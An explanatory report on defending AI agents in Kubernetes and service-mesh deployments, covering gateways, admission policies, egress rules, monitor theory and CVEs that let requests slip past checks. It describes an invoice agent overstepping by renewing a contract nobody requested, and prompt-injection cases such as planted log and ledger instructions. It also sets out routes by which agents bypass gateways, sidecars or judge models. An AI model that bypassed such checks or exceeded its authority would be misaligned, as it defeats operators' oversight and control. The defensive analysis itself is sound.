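Suppose someone has misconfigured the gateway and the call gets through. The tool server asks the API server to update the number of checkout copies. The API server first applies role permissions, which specify what each account may do. According to Kubernetes' *Authorization*, this check uses only a fixed list of facts, including the account, the verb (here "update"), the resource and the namespace. The tool server's role includes scaling in prod-payments, so the request passes this check. The company could withhold permission to scale entirely, but role permissions cannot allow scaling while forbidding a scale of zero copies.

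Kubernetes checks the content of a change at admission, a later stage that a request reaches only if the role permissions allow it. An administrator can write an admission policy as a short expression, and Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* explains that the API server evaluates it directly. The example in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* caps a program at five copies with the expression `object.spec.replicas <= 5`. Podala Narasimha's policy requires more than zero copies and stops agents from deleting workloads or changing the namespaces that run the agents and Kubernetes itself. The API server rejects requests that break these rules.

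| Checkpoint | Information available | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh proxy | Agent's identity, method, path, token | Allow |
| Agent gateway | Agent, user, tool, all arguments, session | Deny |
| Kubernetes role permissions | Tool server's account, verb, resource, namespace | Allow |
| Admission policy | Tool server's account and the content of the change | Deny |

The mesh and the role permissions are the checks a company running ordinary services is most likely to have already, and both allowed the call. The harm came entirely from one argument, which service policies mostly do not inspect.

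Podala Narasimha deliberately enforces the limit twice, at the gateway and in an admission policy. The gateway has more information about the call, including which user and session it came from, and can stop it earlier. The admission policy has less information but is harder to avoid, because it is part of the API server. It still applies if an attacker steals a token and sends a request straight to the API server, bypassing the gateway.

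This works only if the admission policy can identify the request as coming from an agent. The policy printed in the paper applies only to accounts in the "agents" namespace, but in the paper's design the tool server makes the request with its own account from a different namespace, so the policy would skip the call in the example. The paper's list of components fixes this by extending the policy to the tool servers' accounts. Istio's documentation describes a similar problem, in which a service behind a request-level proxy receives the proxy's identity instead of the original caller's. Anyone writing a rule about an agent therefore has to know which identity the request carries where the rule is applied.

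The second check also covers only changes, because Kubernetes does not run admission checks on requests that just read data. If an agent got a direct route to the API server and a token that could read stored passwords, role permissions would be the only protection left.

This is one reason to give the agent no direct route to the API server. In the design, the network blocks such connections, so every action has to pass through the gateway. With a direct route and a suitable token, the agent could cut checkout from twenty copies to one without approval. The admission policy would allow the change because one is more than zero, and the agent would have bypassed the gateway, which sends the request for approval. The agent could also avoid the gateway's rate limits, and it might keep acting after an operator cut it off there.

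In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected two agent programs to an external gateway but left on their built-in tools for running commands, editing files and using the web. The model performed the sensitive action with those tools, bypassing the gateway without any attack on it. The remedy is to disable the overlapping tools and block the agent's other network routes. Kodathala treats this as the job of whoever deploys the agent, since the gateway cannot do it alone.

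### Outbound connections

An agent that has read confidential data can leak it without changing anything in the cluster. The usual control is an outbound allowlist, which blocks every destination not on the list. Older network rules identify destinations by IP address, which works badly for cloud services because their addresses change. Podala Narasimha therefore uses rules based on host names. His agent can reach the cluster's name lookup service, the gateway and one host at Amazon that serves the model.

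Support for these rules varies among cloud providers. Microsoft sells them as an add-on and warns that performance may suffer above roughly 1,000 requests per second from one unit of a program. Google includes them but limits each name to 50 addresses. Amazon's standard network policies do not support them, so its customers must install other software or send outbound traffic through a proxy.

The printed rule lets the agent look up any name, including names outside the allowlist. This leaves a small gap, because a lookup can carry data to whoever runs the server for that name. An administrator can close the gap by restricting lookups to names on the allowlist.

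The model's address has to stay open, and Li and colleagues warned that a hijacked agent can hide stolen data in that traffic. The host name doesn't identify which provider account a request uses. Unless the company runs the model itself, the provider also receives everything in the agent's context in normal use, including any confidential file the agent has read. Podala Narasimha lists this channel among the risks his framework leaves open, and relies on contracts with the provider and on keeping sensitive data out of the context. Google offers a service that limits where data can go even when a request has valid credentials.

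A company can also put a gateway on this route. agentgateway's *Ambient Egress* describes how to send a mesh's traffic to AI providers through agentgateway. The company can then check those requests at the gateway, but it still has to decide which text may leave.

### The seven layers and what they leave open

These controls belong to a framework of seven layers.

| Layer | Main controls |
|---|---|
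| Identity | A separate account for each agent, with authority delegated by the user |
| Authorization and admission | Role permissions and admission policies |
| Execution isolation | Sandboxes for code the agent writes |
| Network | Outbound allowlists |
| Tool mediation | The agent gateway and its policy engine |
| Data and secrets | Credentials kept out of the context, and separate agents for reading and planning |
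| Runtime detection | Alerts, and software that can stop a suspicious process |

Human approvals, budgets and automatic cut-offs apply across all the layers and are the main protection when there is no attacker. For example, an agent stuck in a loop of restarts gets a set number of attempts before the cut-off stops it and alerts an engineer.

Podala Narasimha argues that the planted log line would have to get past three independent defences. The first is a separate reading agent, which passes a summary of the log to the planning agent as quoted text. But a model may still follow a quoted instruction, so only the other two defences, the gateway and the admission policy, offer a guarantee. Those two are less independent if the same person writes both rules and makes the same mistake in each.

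The most important risk he leaves open is a harmful action that complies with policy. Both rules forbid running zero copies of checkout but allow one, which could bring down a busy payment service almost as surely. An administrator could set a higher minimum, but would need to know the right number for every service, and that number may change with the time of day. A policy can block arguments that somebody has already identified as dangerous, but it provides no check on whether a permitted restart is a good idea.

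In production, that judgement passes to the engineer who approves the call. Approval takes time, and Podala Narasimha expects people to tire of it. Agents can also propose a change for someone to review instead of making it directly. A hijacked agent could still submit a subtly harmful proposal or a misleading summary of a fault, and he acknowledges that the only control then is the quality of the review. The isolation software, policy engines and meshes may also have flaws of their own, and the many separate policies can become inconsistent over time.

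The paper doesn't measure how many attacks the framework stops, how much it slows an agent or how many approvals it generates, and it reports no attempts to break the framework. A table shows at least two layers acting against each of ten kinds of threat, but the ratings are the author's own judgement. He proposes several experiments for later work, including one in which testers would switch off the layers above each checkpoint to see whether that checkpoint could prevent the harm alone. This test would quickly reveal an admission policy that applied to the wrong account.

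## Why policies written for fixed services fit agents badly

The rule between Service 1 and Service 2 could be short because Service 1 had one narrow job. An agent with an open-ended job needs more permissions, and somebody has to choose them before it starts. This is hard because nobody can list the agent's actions beforehand, calls that are harmless individually can cause harm together, a permitted call may have nothing to do with the task, and data can become more sensitive when an agent combines it. Better policies solve some of these problems, usually by blocking or delaying some legitimate work.

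### Actions nobody listed

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that policy authors can no longer know which operations they will have to govern. In their example, a support agent decides to email a summary to another company. The model generates the recipient, subject and text when it acts, so nobody could have listed that exact email in advance. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which is piloting a system that checks agents' actions.

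An agent can call only the tools that somebody connected to it, and a rule can cover arguments its author has never seen. For example, a rule that limits email to approved partners applies whatever text the model writes. A command line is an exception, because that single tool can do almost anything. It is harder to predict which tools and limits the agent's work will require.

A policy that refuses everything it does not list prevents unexpected actions from doing damage, but it also blocks useful ones. An agent investigating a slow website might need a database log that nobody thought to list. The company can make the agent wait while someone adds the permission, or it can grant broad access from the start. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, notes that policy owners may grant too much just to avoid support tickets.

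When an agent attempts an action that Oswal and Cadeddu's system has no definition for, the system refuses it and records the attempt, and an operator decides whether to define the action. The record has one row for each type of action, because agents tend to retry refused actions and could otherwise fill the record. It includes argument names but not their values, since nobody has yet determined which values are sensitive.

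The operator still has to judge whether the agent should have the permission. Silverlock warns that repeated refusals are weak evidence of a real need, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. An unused permission may also still be needed for a rare recovery procedure.

Oswal and Cadeddu write that the checks add a network round trip, a policy evaluation and a write to storage before each action, and that every agent needs a helper program to manage its identity. If the checking service goes down, every agent that depends on it stops. They think stopping is the right choice for a security control, but they report no measured outcomes from their pilots. They consider this arrangement unnecessary for an agent that has a small, fixed set of actions, stays within one organization and will never have to prove to an outsider what it did. For that kind of agent,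 they recommend simpler checks inside its own program.

### Harm spread over several calls

Suppose an agent has 20 tools and the policy permits all of them. The agent can make 400 ordered pairs of calls and 3.2 million (20⁵) ordered sequences of five, before counting the arguments, which is too many for anyone to review one at a time. One tool might read HR files and another might send messages outside the company. The agent may need both, but it could leak personal data by using the first and then the second.

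One rule can cover many sequences, so the problem is not as bad as the number makes it look. The table compares two rules for this agent, assuming that one tool reads HR files and another contacts the outside world.

| Rule | What the checkpoint has to remember | Five-step sequences ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Never contact outside hosts | Nothing | 723,901 |
| Send nothing outside after reading HR files | Whether the agent has read an HR file | 72,296 |

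Both rules prevent the leak. The rule without memory blocks about ten times as many sequences, most of which never send anything after an HR read. Remembering a single fact therefore avoids blocking a lot of legitimate work. Real agents don't choose tools at random, so the proportions would differ in practice.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a checkpoint of this kind can and cannot do. Schneider's subject is the monitor, a mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program before it breaks a policy. Firewalls are monitors, and so is an agent gateway. Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

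- The monitor can judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right. A monitor cannot see the future, so it cannot let a violation pass in the hope that the program will make up for it.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties, which roughly state that some bad thing never happens. Both rules in the table qualify. Schneider's example, which forbids sending messages after reading a file, is nearly the same as the HR rule. The monitor has two states. It starts in "no file read", where the program may send messages. Reading a file moves it to "file read", where the program may still read files but the monitor blocks any attempt to send messages.

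A monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce a policy that nobody is locked out of a resource forever, because however long someone has waited, access might still come. It can enforce a maximum waiting time. *More Enforceable Security Policies* shows that monitors can enforce more policies if they can also insert actions or hold them back. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this work to agents and finds that a gate in front of irreversible actions cannot enforce everything these monitors can. For instance, it cannot ensure that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because there is no confirmation yet when the payment request arrives, and the gate cannot reverse the payment after it goes through.

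The most important policies that fail Schneider's conditions concern information flow. Suppose a company wants outsiders to learn nothing from its HR files. An agent reads the files and then tells a supplier that an order will go out in March. The message leaks information if the agent chose March because the files mention layoffs in February, but not if it would have chosen March anyway. The message is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require knowing what the agent would have written if the files had been different.

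Companies therefore use a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending anything after an HR read. Schneider shows that a stricter rule is a safe substitute but may also block harmless runs, and in the extreme case it permits nothing. Under the HR rule, an agent that looks up a team's size cannot then order the team's lunch from an outside caterer.

Some rules that pass Schneider's test still depend on a judgement. Ray describes an assistant with three policies: keep each recipient's total payments below a daily cap, send nothing after the user revokes access, and never email personal information to anyone not on an approved list. A gate can enforce the first two exactly by keeping a total for each recipient and recording the revocation. The third requires recognizing personal information in free text, and any classifier or language model that does this will sometimes be wrong.

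Policies with memory are also harder to write and analyze. The policy in *Tether*'s experiments has 24 rules and many allowlists and exemptions. Ray proves that if a policy language includes two counters that can go up and down, no program can always determine whether a policy will ever block anything. Policies can still be analyzed in a more restricted language whose counters only go up, and such a language is enough to express spending caps.

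### A payment the agent was allowed to make

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes an invoice-processing agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. Policy may permit both the vendor and the amount, but renewal means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would recognize a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop because the renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may conclude that renewing is part of the job.

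This example involves no attacker, and all the access checks can work as designed. A stricter policy that required an approved invoice and a matching purchase order could still have blocked the renewal payment without any information about the agent's reasons. The company had probably relied on its staff to apply that condition without being told, and it would need to find and write down many others like it. Even then, a vendor could send a renewal invoice against an old purchase order, and the payment would look like any other.

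OpenAI suggests asking about an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can finish before someone or something else makes an independent decision. Without a further check, the invoice agent can commit the company to a contract. If new commitments require approval, the most it can do alone is pay an invoice.

### Data that becomes sensitive when combined

Suppose a payroll table lists salaries by employee number without names, and a staff directory matches the numbers to names. The company might let many people read one or the other. An agent that reads both can list what everyone earns. A curious employee could do the same, but an agent can work through thousands of files quickly and may combine them without anyone intending it.

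Evidence for this problem is thin. Valente and Zalewski mention that agents increasingly aggregate and reason across large collections of unstructured data, but describe no case in which this caused harm.

A monitor can forbid a combination that somebody has identified, for example by blocking the payroll table after an agent has read the directory. Identifying the combinations is difficult, since 1,000 files make 499,500 pairs. Silverlock proposes that every item an agent retrieves keep a label showing where it came from and whose authority the agent used to get it. The system would compare those labels with the permissions of whoever receives the output.

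The system can't rely on the model to preserve labels when writing, so a cautious system would have to apply every label in the context to everything the agent produces. After reading one confidential file, the agent could no longer answer most people's questions. Each source behind the salary list is harmless alone, so labels would also miss the list unless someone had marked the combination as sensitive. Silverlock identifies no widely deployed system that tracks data from retrieval to the final answer.

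### Authority for one task

A common reply to these problems is to give an agent permissions for its present task only. In Silverlock's design, someone defines a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system combines the template with the permissions of the user and the agent, much as Red Hat's intersection rule does:

task permissions = template ∩ user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

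Resource owners can add further restrictions. The resulting permissions might let the agent read three named tables for the next ten minutes. The agent cannot expand these permissions while it works, and its credential expires by the time the task ends. The company needs one template for each kind of task, however many times the task runs.

This would stop the invoice agent if its template covered paying invoices but not making new agreements. It works best for repeated tasks, such as a nightly comparison of two ledgers, for which someone can write a tight template. An agent asked to "find out why the website is slow" might need access to almost any system. A tight template would stop that investigation halfway, and loosening it would restore the broad access it was meant to remove.

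In its guide, OpenAI recommends that an agent pause and request approval when a legitimate task goes beyond its original scope. It also warns that users may turn to agents with less oversight if controls make ordinary work too difficult.

### Permissions that shrink during a task

Task permissions alone do not prevent harmful sequences of actions, because an agent may need both to read sensitive data and to send data out. Silverlock addresses this with the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions after particular events and never restores them during the same task. The ratchet is a practical version of Schneider's two-state monitor.

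Silverlock's worked example is a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night. It has ten minutes. It may fetch the report, read the ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance team's channel. The run goes like this:

1. The agent fetches the report, which policy classifies as protected. The program around the model holds the report back before the model can see it.
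2. The system removes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk. Every checkpoint has to confirm that it has applied the new restrictions.
3. The model receives the report and reads the two ledgers.
4. A memo in one ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent attempts to do so.
5. The request fails because the agent lost access to the support desk in step 2. The network also refuses a direct connection.

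The summary could still leak data, so the agent cannot write it freely. A separate program accepts only a status and some totals in a fixed format and posts them to one fixed channel. As long as the agent can't get around the checkpoints and nobody has compromised the finance channel, the model has no way to send the account history out, even if it follows the planted instruction completely.

The same restriction prevents the agent from opening a support case when it finds a real error in the processor's report, even though its original permissions allowed this. A person cannot lift the restriction and has to authorize a new task, which may receive the protected data only under equally strict limits. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will block harmless work, and proposes using those refusals to improve later templates. The switch to tighter permissions also takes time, and if any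 checkpoint fails to confirm it, the model never receives the report.

*The Agent Access Model* is a design without test results. Other recent designs let a monitor store values as well as states. In *Trident* (2026), a rule can save a field from one tool's result and use it to check a later call. Such a rule could require a payment to go to the account number that an earlier lookup returned. The rule can set the stored value only once in a run, so a poisoned document read later could not replace it.

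### Approval by a person

Human approval is the most flexible of these replies because a person can recognize that a renewal is a new contract. But it also brings delay and the reflexive clicking that South warned about. Silverlock compares approval prompts for agents with Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that users learned to click through it.

Silverlock would reserve approval for new task templates and for a few high-risk actions within a task's permissions. Everything else would go ahead or fail automatically. OpenAI similarly recommends clear thresholds and showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource and the destination. A request to "renew this contract for a year" describes what the reviewer is agreeing to far better than "use the payment service".

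An approval step controls only the actions that come after it. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. Even if it needs approval to send a reply, it has already read sensitive records by then and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route.

### Decisions based on context

The remaining response is to have a language model judge whether a call makes sense in context. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a preview feature that does this for Google Cloud customers. A judge model checks each proposed tool call against company rules written in plain language and against the user's request, and the call must pass both checks.

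In Google's example, a finance agent can search files, send email and delete drafts. A rule keeps quarterly results inside the company until they are public. The judge lets the agent email the controller but blocks an email to an outside investor. When a planning document contains hidden instructions to delete some drafts, the judge blocks the deletion too, because the user did not request it. Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary, and recommends a trial run before enforcement and other controls alongside the judge.

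This addresses the invoice problem more directly than a fixed rule does, because the judge can compare the renewal with what the user asked for. Google's Beyond Zero describes a much larger version of the idea.

### Beyond Zero

In *Beyond Zero*, a May 2026 preprint, Valente and Zalewski propose deciding access separately for each action on each resource, for employees as well as agents. BeyondCorp approved access application by application, which they consider too coarse now that agents can read so much data so quickly.

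At the bottom is what they call a floor, a set of fixed rules that applies to every request. (The floors in *AutoCedar* were requests that a policy had to allow, whereas this one is a minimum level of protection.) Above the floor is a reasoning engine that considers the circumstances and can interrupt an action that looks risky. The architecture has four components:

- **Autonomous Governance** builds a model of the company from HR records, project systems and past activity. It uses AI to describe who people are and what they are working on, and to classify how sensitive each document is.
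- **Event Intake** collects activity logs from servers, employees' devices and agents. For agents, these include prompts, plans and tool calls.
- **The Reasoning Engine** decides whether an action is safe, given what the system knows about the user and the resource. It returns a verdict of allow, deny or challenge.
- **Challenge Infrastructure** handles the requests that need more evidence. It might ask for a written reason, a touch of a security key, a selfie or a manager's approval. It can also apply a containment, which revokes some or all of a user's access and may last until the security team has interviewed them.

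Having a language model reason about every request would slow everyone down, so the system does much of the reasoning beforehand. Autonomous Governance might record that an employee is currently assigned to three customers, and a fast check can use that fact when the employee opens a file. Slower analysis runs separately and checks for patterns, such as someone opening 500% more files than their colleagues. Its findings can affect later decisions, including those in other applications.

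The paper's main example involves an internal agent called SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports:

1. SalesGenie tries to open a highly sensitive strategic planning document in Google Drive.
2. The older BeyondCorp check finds valid certificates for the agent and its user, and confirms that both may access sales reports. It allows the request.
3. Beyond Zero looks at the user, who works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast and has recently tried to open other material unrelated to that work.
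4. It looks at the document, which is in the company's highest tier of sensitivity and which normally only the Strategy and Finance teams read.
5. A policy requires a relevant work assignment for documents in that tier. The user has none, so the verdict is a challenge. The user has to confirm that they intended the agent to open the document and then get approval from the team that owns it.
6. The user fails the challenges. A slower analysis of recent activity may also find signs that the user is trying to take data out of the company. The system then contains the user.

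The first challenge in step 5 would help against prompt injection, because an honest user would not confirm a request they never made. The owner's approval would help against a dishonest user.

However, the rule that stops SalesGenie is fixed. It requires a work assignment for the most sensitive documents, and an ordinary policy engine could enforce it with the right facts. AI helps by classifying the documents and tracking people's assignments, which few companies could do by hand. A simpler rule that limited the document to Strategy and Finance would also have stopped the agent. The example therefore supports checking access to each document, using good data about it, more than it supports having a model decide on access in real time.

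Challenges also only work if a person is available to answer them. If an agent works overnight without a user, a challenge would stop it until someone responded.

### Objections to Beyond Zero

A model that judges access can be wrong in both directions, and small error rates add up over a long task. Ray gives a formula for the simplest case. If a judge misses a share β of harmful calls and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of H harmful attempts gets through is

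1 − (1 − β)^H

If a judge misses 5% of harmful calls, an agent that makes 20 harmful attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Similarly, a judge that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless calls will interrupt about a third of tasks that take 20 calls. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors are unlikely to be independent and an agent may try something different after a refusal. Making the judge stricter reduces the misses but blocks more legitimate calls. In Ray's tests, one gate stopped most of the attacks that had been succeeding, but it blocked 78% of all calls.

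An attacker can also influence the judge. Silverlock points out that text that manipulates an agent can also affect a system's estimate of what the user intended. Ray found that planted text made most of the tested judges miss more violations. In Beyond Zero, an attacker might instead target the facts prepared in advance. If this led the system to classify the planning document as routine, the fast check would let SalesGenie read it.

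A mistaken judge can do less damage if it can only add restrictions. Schneider showed that a program running under several monitors has to satisfy all of their policies. A judge added to a fixed floor of rules therefore cannot approve anything the floor forbids. OpenAI similarly says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

Beyond Zero mostly fits this description, but Valente and Zalewski expect the engine to relax some controls eventually. It might not require a security key from someone who appears at their usual time and place. An attacker who could imitate that routine would then face fewer checks than under a fixed policy.

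Fixed policies are also easier to verify, because nobody can offer a proof like Cedar's for a language model's verdicts. Valente and Zalewski give this as a reason for keeping the fixed layer. According to InfoQ's September 2026 report on Beyond Zero, commenters on the forum Hacker News were blunter, and one wrote that "non-deterministic access controls are a terrible idea". Silverlock considers the two approaches compatible but would start by reducing what an agent can do, which leaves the judge fewer decisions to get wrong.

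The paper contains no measurements of attacks stopped, legitimate requests challenged, or delay. Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva quoted by InfoQ, calls it "aspirational" and notes that Google has deployed the system only internally and has not finished all the components. Writing for Google in July, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) said in *Going Beyond Zero* that early internal deployments were improving the detection of access abuse and the protection of intellectual property, but they gave no figures. They promised further papers with implementation data, but no second paper in the series appears to have come out by early December.

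## Published flaws that let traffic past the checks

Every control described so far depends on software reading each request correctly and on no request bypassing it, but that software has bugs. When someone finds a serious one, the project usually publishes a bulletin, and the flaw is listed in CVE, a public register of software flaws. Several other databases copy these entries. Most entries include a severity score out of 10, based on how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much harm it could do. A score of 7 or more counts as high, and 9 or more as critical.

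These records prove that a kind of failure occurs in real code, but they don't show how often. Istio's *Security Bulletins* lists 55 entries between May 2019 and June 2026. Many concern crashes rather than bypassed checks, and a project will probably publish more bulletins if more researchers examine it, so the total is a poor measure of Istio's safety.

The records are also weak evidence of whether attackers have used the flaws. Bugwadia (2026), in *Kyverno Security Advisory*, announced fixes for two flaws in the policy engine Kyverno and reported no evidence that anyone was exploiting them, but unnoticed or unreported attacks could still have happened. Even when attackers use a flaw, the records rarely show whether an AI agent was involved.

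### Two programs that read the same request differently

A proxy and the service behind it may interpret the same request differently. In May 2021, Istio disclosed a flaw of this kind in its path-based rules (Istio, 2021). If a rule blocked "/admin", a request that wrote the path with extra or encoded slashes did not match the rule, so the proxy let it through. Some services treat these spellings as the same path, so they returned the page that the rule was meant to protect.

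The flaw affected rules that list paths to block and rules that allow everything except listed paths. A rule that allowed only "/public" was safe, because the proxy rejects any path that doesn't match the rule. Istio's fix gave administrators more ways to normalize paths (convert different spellings to a single form before comparing them), but they still have to choose the right one. According to Istio's *Security Best Practices*, the default setting doesn't merge repeated slashes, and there is no clear standard for how a service should handle them. Istio considers it practically impossible to work out what happens to a path beyond the proxy in a system with many layers.

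The same kind of flaw appeared again in 2026. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-33186* (2026) describes one in gRPC-Go, a library that services use to call each other. The library's router accepted malformed paths that its authorization check did not recognize, so rules that blocked particular paths could fail to block them. In March, Istio (2026) reported that Envoy, the proxy it uses, joined several values of one header into a single string before checking them, which could also defeat a rule. A later Istio bulletin (2026) lists three more flaws in how Envoy reads paths, involving parameters attached to parts of a path.

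Agent gateways have more to interpret, because they read the arguments of tool calls and sometimes translate them into another format. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, describes three mismatches between what a gateway checks and what the tool receives:

- **Translation.** When a gateway turned a tool call into an ordinary web request, the arguments could change parts of the request they were not supposed to touch. Another researcher found this problem in all four gateways they tested. OSV's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026) rates it 4.9 for agentgateway.
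- **Size limits.** agentgateway showed its policy only the first part of a very long request but forwarded the whole request to the tool.
- **Sessions.** agentgateway could apply the policy for one route while sending the call over a connection that belonged to another.

Guan found the last two, and version 1.4.0 of agentgateway addresses both. A policy can now detect when part of the request is missing. However, a "deny" rule that needs the missing part fails to evaluate and so blocks nothing. Rego and Cedar have the same weakness. Guan repeats the project's advice to use rules that state what to allow or require, since those block the request when they fail to evaluate. The July 2026 version of MCP removes protocol sessions, so the session mismatch cannot arise there, but translation and size limits can still cause problems.

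Proofs about policies do not prevent these flaws. Cedar's analysis could correctly prove that a policy never allows access to "/admin", but the service could still grant that access if the decision point evaluated a different request from the one the service carried out.

These mismatches matter more for an agent than for Service 1, whose code fixes the path, because an attacker who hijacks the agent can influence its arguments. Even without an attacker, an agent that keeps rewording a refused request might find a spelling that gets past the checks.

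### Routes with no check

In Istio's standard design, the proxy is a "sidecar" that runs in the same pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together) as the program it serves. Network rules inside the pod redirect the program's traffic through the proxy. Some traffic can bypass it because the rules redirect only TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, and administrators can exclude particular ports.

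More seriously, the program may be able to remove the redirection rules or replace the proxy. The Istio project therefore promises only that "a client may not bypass another pod's sidecar". An attacker who takes over the operations agent's pod can avoid the agent's own proxy, but the proxy beside the tool server still checks whatever arrives there. Outbound traffic to the internet has no equivalent protection. Istio has a setting that restricts a program to registered destinations, but the project says people commonly mistake it for a security policy.

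Istio's *Security Model* advises companies to assume that an attacker who compromises a program has also compromised its sidecar, including the private key for the program's certificate. The attacker could copy the key and use the agent's identity elsewhere, which would undo much of the benefit of keeping credentials out of the model's context.

Prompt injection alone doesn't give an attacker this much control. An agent that can only send tool calls to a gateway can't change its proxy, whatever instructions a planted document contains. An agent that runs shell commands or its own code inside the pod may be able to change it. Companies that need such agents have a good reason to run that code in a separate sandbox.

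The sidecar design assumes that the program it serves cooperates. That is reasonable for a service whose developers want its traffic encrypted and checked, since the sidecar saves them from writing the security code themselves and they have no reason to remove it. The sidecar also catches many honest mistakes by an agent. But if the agent has been hijacked or is misaligned, the company is relying on a control that the agent may be able to switch off.

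Istio's newer "ambient" mode moves the proxy out of the pod and onto the machine, where the program cannot control it. But this proxy can access the private keys of every program on the machine, so anyone who compromises it can impersonate any of them, though not programs on other machines.

Bugs can also let through traffic that the design was supposed to block. Cilium is networking software that enforces Kubernetes network rules. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33726* (2026) reports that, under a particular combination of settings, Cilium failed to enforce inbound rules on some traffic between programs on the same machine. One of those settings is off by default, but Cilium turns it on automatically in several common cloud setups, including some on Amazon and Azure. OSV's *CVE-2026-33726* (2026) gives the flaw a moderate severity score of 5.4. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26963* (2026) describes another Cilium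 flaw, which wrongly permitted traffic from other machines when three features were on together.

Tool servers and gateways sometimes lack checks on older interfaces that they apply on newer ones. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases lets a company restrict each tool to callers with particular permissions. GitLab's *CVE-2026-11719* (2026) reports that the Toolbox enforced those restrictions for one version of MCP but not for three older versions, so a client with read-only permission could run administrative tools. Six weeks later, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14537* (2026) described a similar gap in the Toolbox's older web endpoints, which an administrator had to switch on. The flaw affected versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0, required no login to exploit, and scored 9.8 on one version of the severity scale and 8.1 on a newer one. GitLab's *GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp* (2026) reports that in Obot, an MCP gateway, any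 logged-in user who had a tool server's ID could connect to it because the connection endpoint did not apply the access rules.

### Identities issued to the wrong machine

SPIRE attests a machine before any program on it, so an error at that step affects everything after it. According to NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.14.6*, a copy of the project's release notes from April 2026, SPIRE verified the signature on one copy of a machine's Amazon identity document but read the machine's identity from a second copy, which the sender controlled. An attacker who controlled any Amazon virtual machine could make it pass as any other.

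A month later, NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.15.1* described a similar mistake in SPIRE's handling of Microsoft's Azure. SPIRE confirmed that one certificate came from Azure but checked the document's signature against a different certificate. An attacker could therefore forge a document and impersonate any virtual machine. In both cases, SPIRE checked one piece of data and relied on another, as the gateways had done with tool calls.

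An impostor machine could request the certificates of programs registered to the real machine. A mesh rule would then accept the impostor as the payments agent, for example, and the log would record the wrong caller. Exploiting these flaws requires control of a machine that can contact the SPIRE server, so an agent limited to a few tools could not exploit them.

INCIBE's *CVE-2021-27099* (2021) concerns an earlier SPIRE flaw in the same Amazon component, which could issue an arbitrary identity if SPIRE built names from machine tags and the attacker controlled a tag. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-27098* (2021) describes an older interface that could issue a certificate for a program the requesting machine had no authority to serve. OSV's *GHSA-h746-rm5q-8mgq* (2021) rates the severity of that flaw at 8.1.

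### Defaults and rules that allow too much

By default, Istio accepts unencrypted connections as well as mutual TLS, so that companies can adopt mutual TLS gradually. The project recommends switching to the strict setting when possible. Until a company switches, callers that present no certificate can still connect unless another rule blocks them.

Other defaults take effect when something breaks. Istio checks login tokens with keys it fetches from the token issuer. Until March 2026, if it could not get them, it used publicly known built-in keys, so an attacker could forge a valid token. Istio scored this flaw 8.7. LiteLLM, a popular gateway for AI models and tools, had a similar problem. MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026) records that when a caller's key failed the check, one part of the gateway could treat the caller as having an empty login and let the request reach the tools.

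Some rules match more than their authors intended. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39350* explains that Istio treated a dot in a service account's name as a wildcard. A rule that allowed one account could therefore allow others with similar names, and a rule that blocked an account could miss some of them. The flaw affected releases up to 1.29.1, and Istio (2026) rated it 5.4 in April. Docker's *CVE-2026-56743* describes a Cilium rule meant to admit traffic from certain network addresses. On clusters with a custom name, the rule also admitted other programs in the same namespace. Someone reviewing the written policy would not have noticed either problem.

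The worst case was in Kyverno, a policy engine that applies admission policies to Kubernetes. It lets the administrator of a single namespace write policies that look up information from the API server. OSV's *CVE-2026-22039* (2026) reports that Kyverno made those lookups with its own powerful account. An administrator could therefore reach namespaces where they had no permissions. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, in this case within the policy engine itself.

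Permission to configure the mesh can also be dangerous. Istio acknowledges that someone allowed to create routing rules in one namespace can redirect traffic coming from others. Its March 2026 bulletin on the problem covers every release with the relevant option. Insinuator, a security blog, reports that Kubeflow, which runs machine learning work on Kubernetes, gave users permissions that let them steal authorization tokens this way. Kubeflow has since removed those permissions. An operations agent that edits a cluster's configuration might well hold similar ones, and it could then redirect traffic from other namespaces even if its role looked limited to one.

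### Fixed flaws that return

All four classes have recurred. In 2020, Istio fixed an error in how some rules matched wildcards in callers' identities, six years before the flaw with dots. In May 2021, it disclosed that a gateway setting let outside clients reach internal services without an authorization check, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The table shows the fixes for some of the main cases.

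| Software | What went wrong | Date | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Istio | Proxy and service read paths differently | May 2021 | 8.1 | 1.8.6, 1.9.5 |
| gRPC-Go | Router and access check read paths differently | March 2026 | 9.1 | 1.79.3 |
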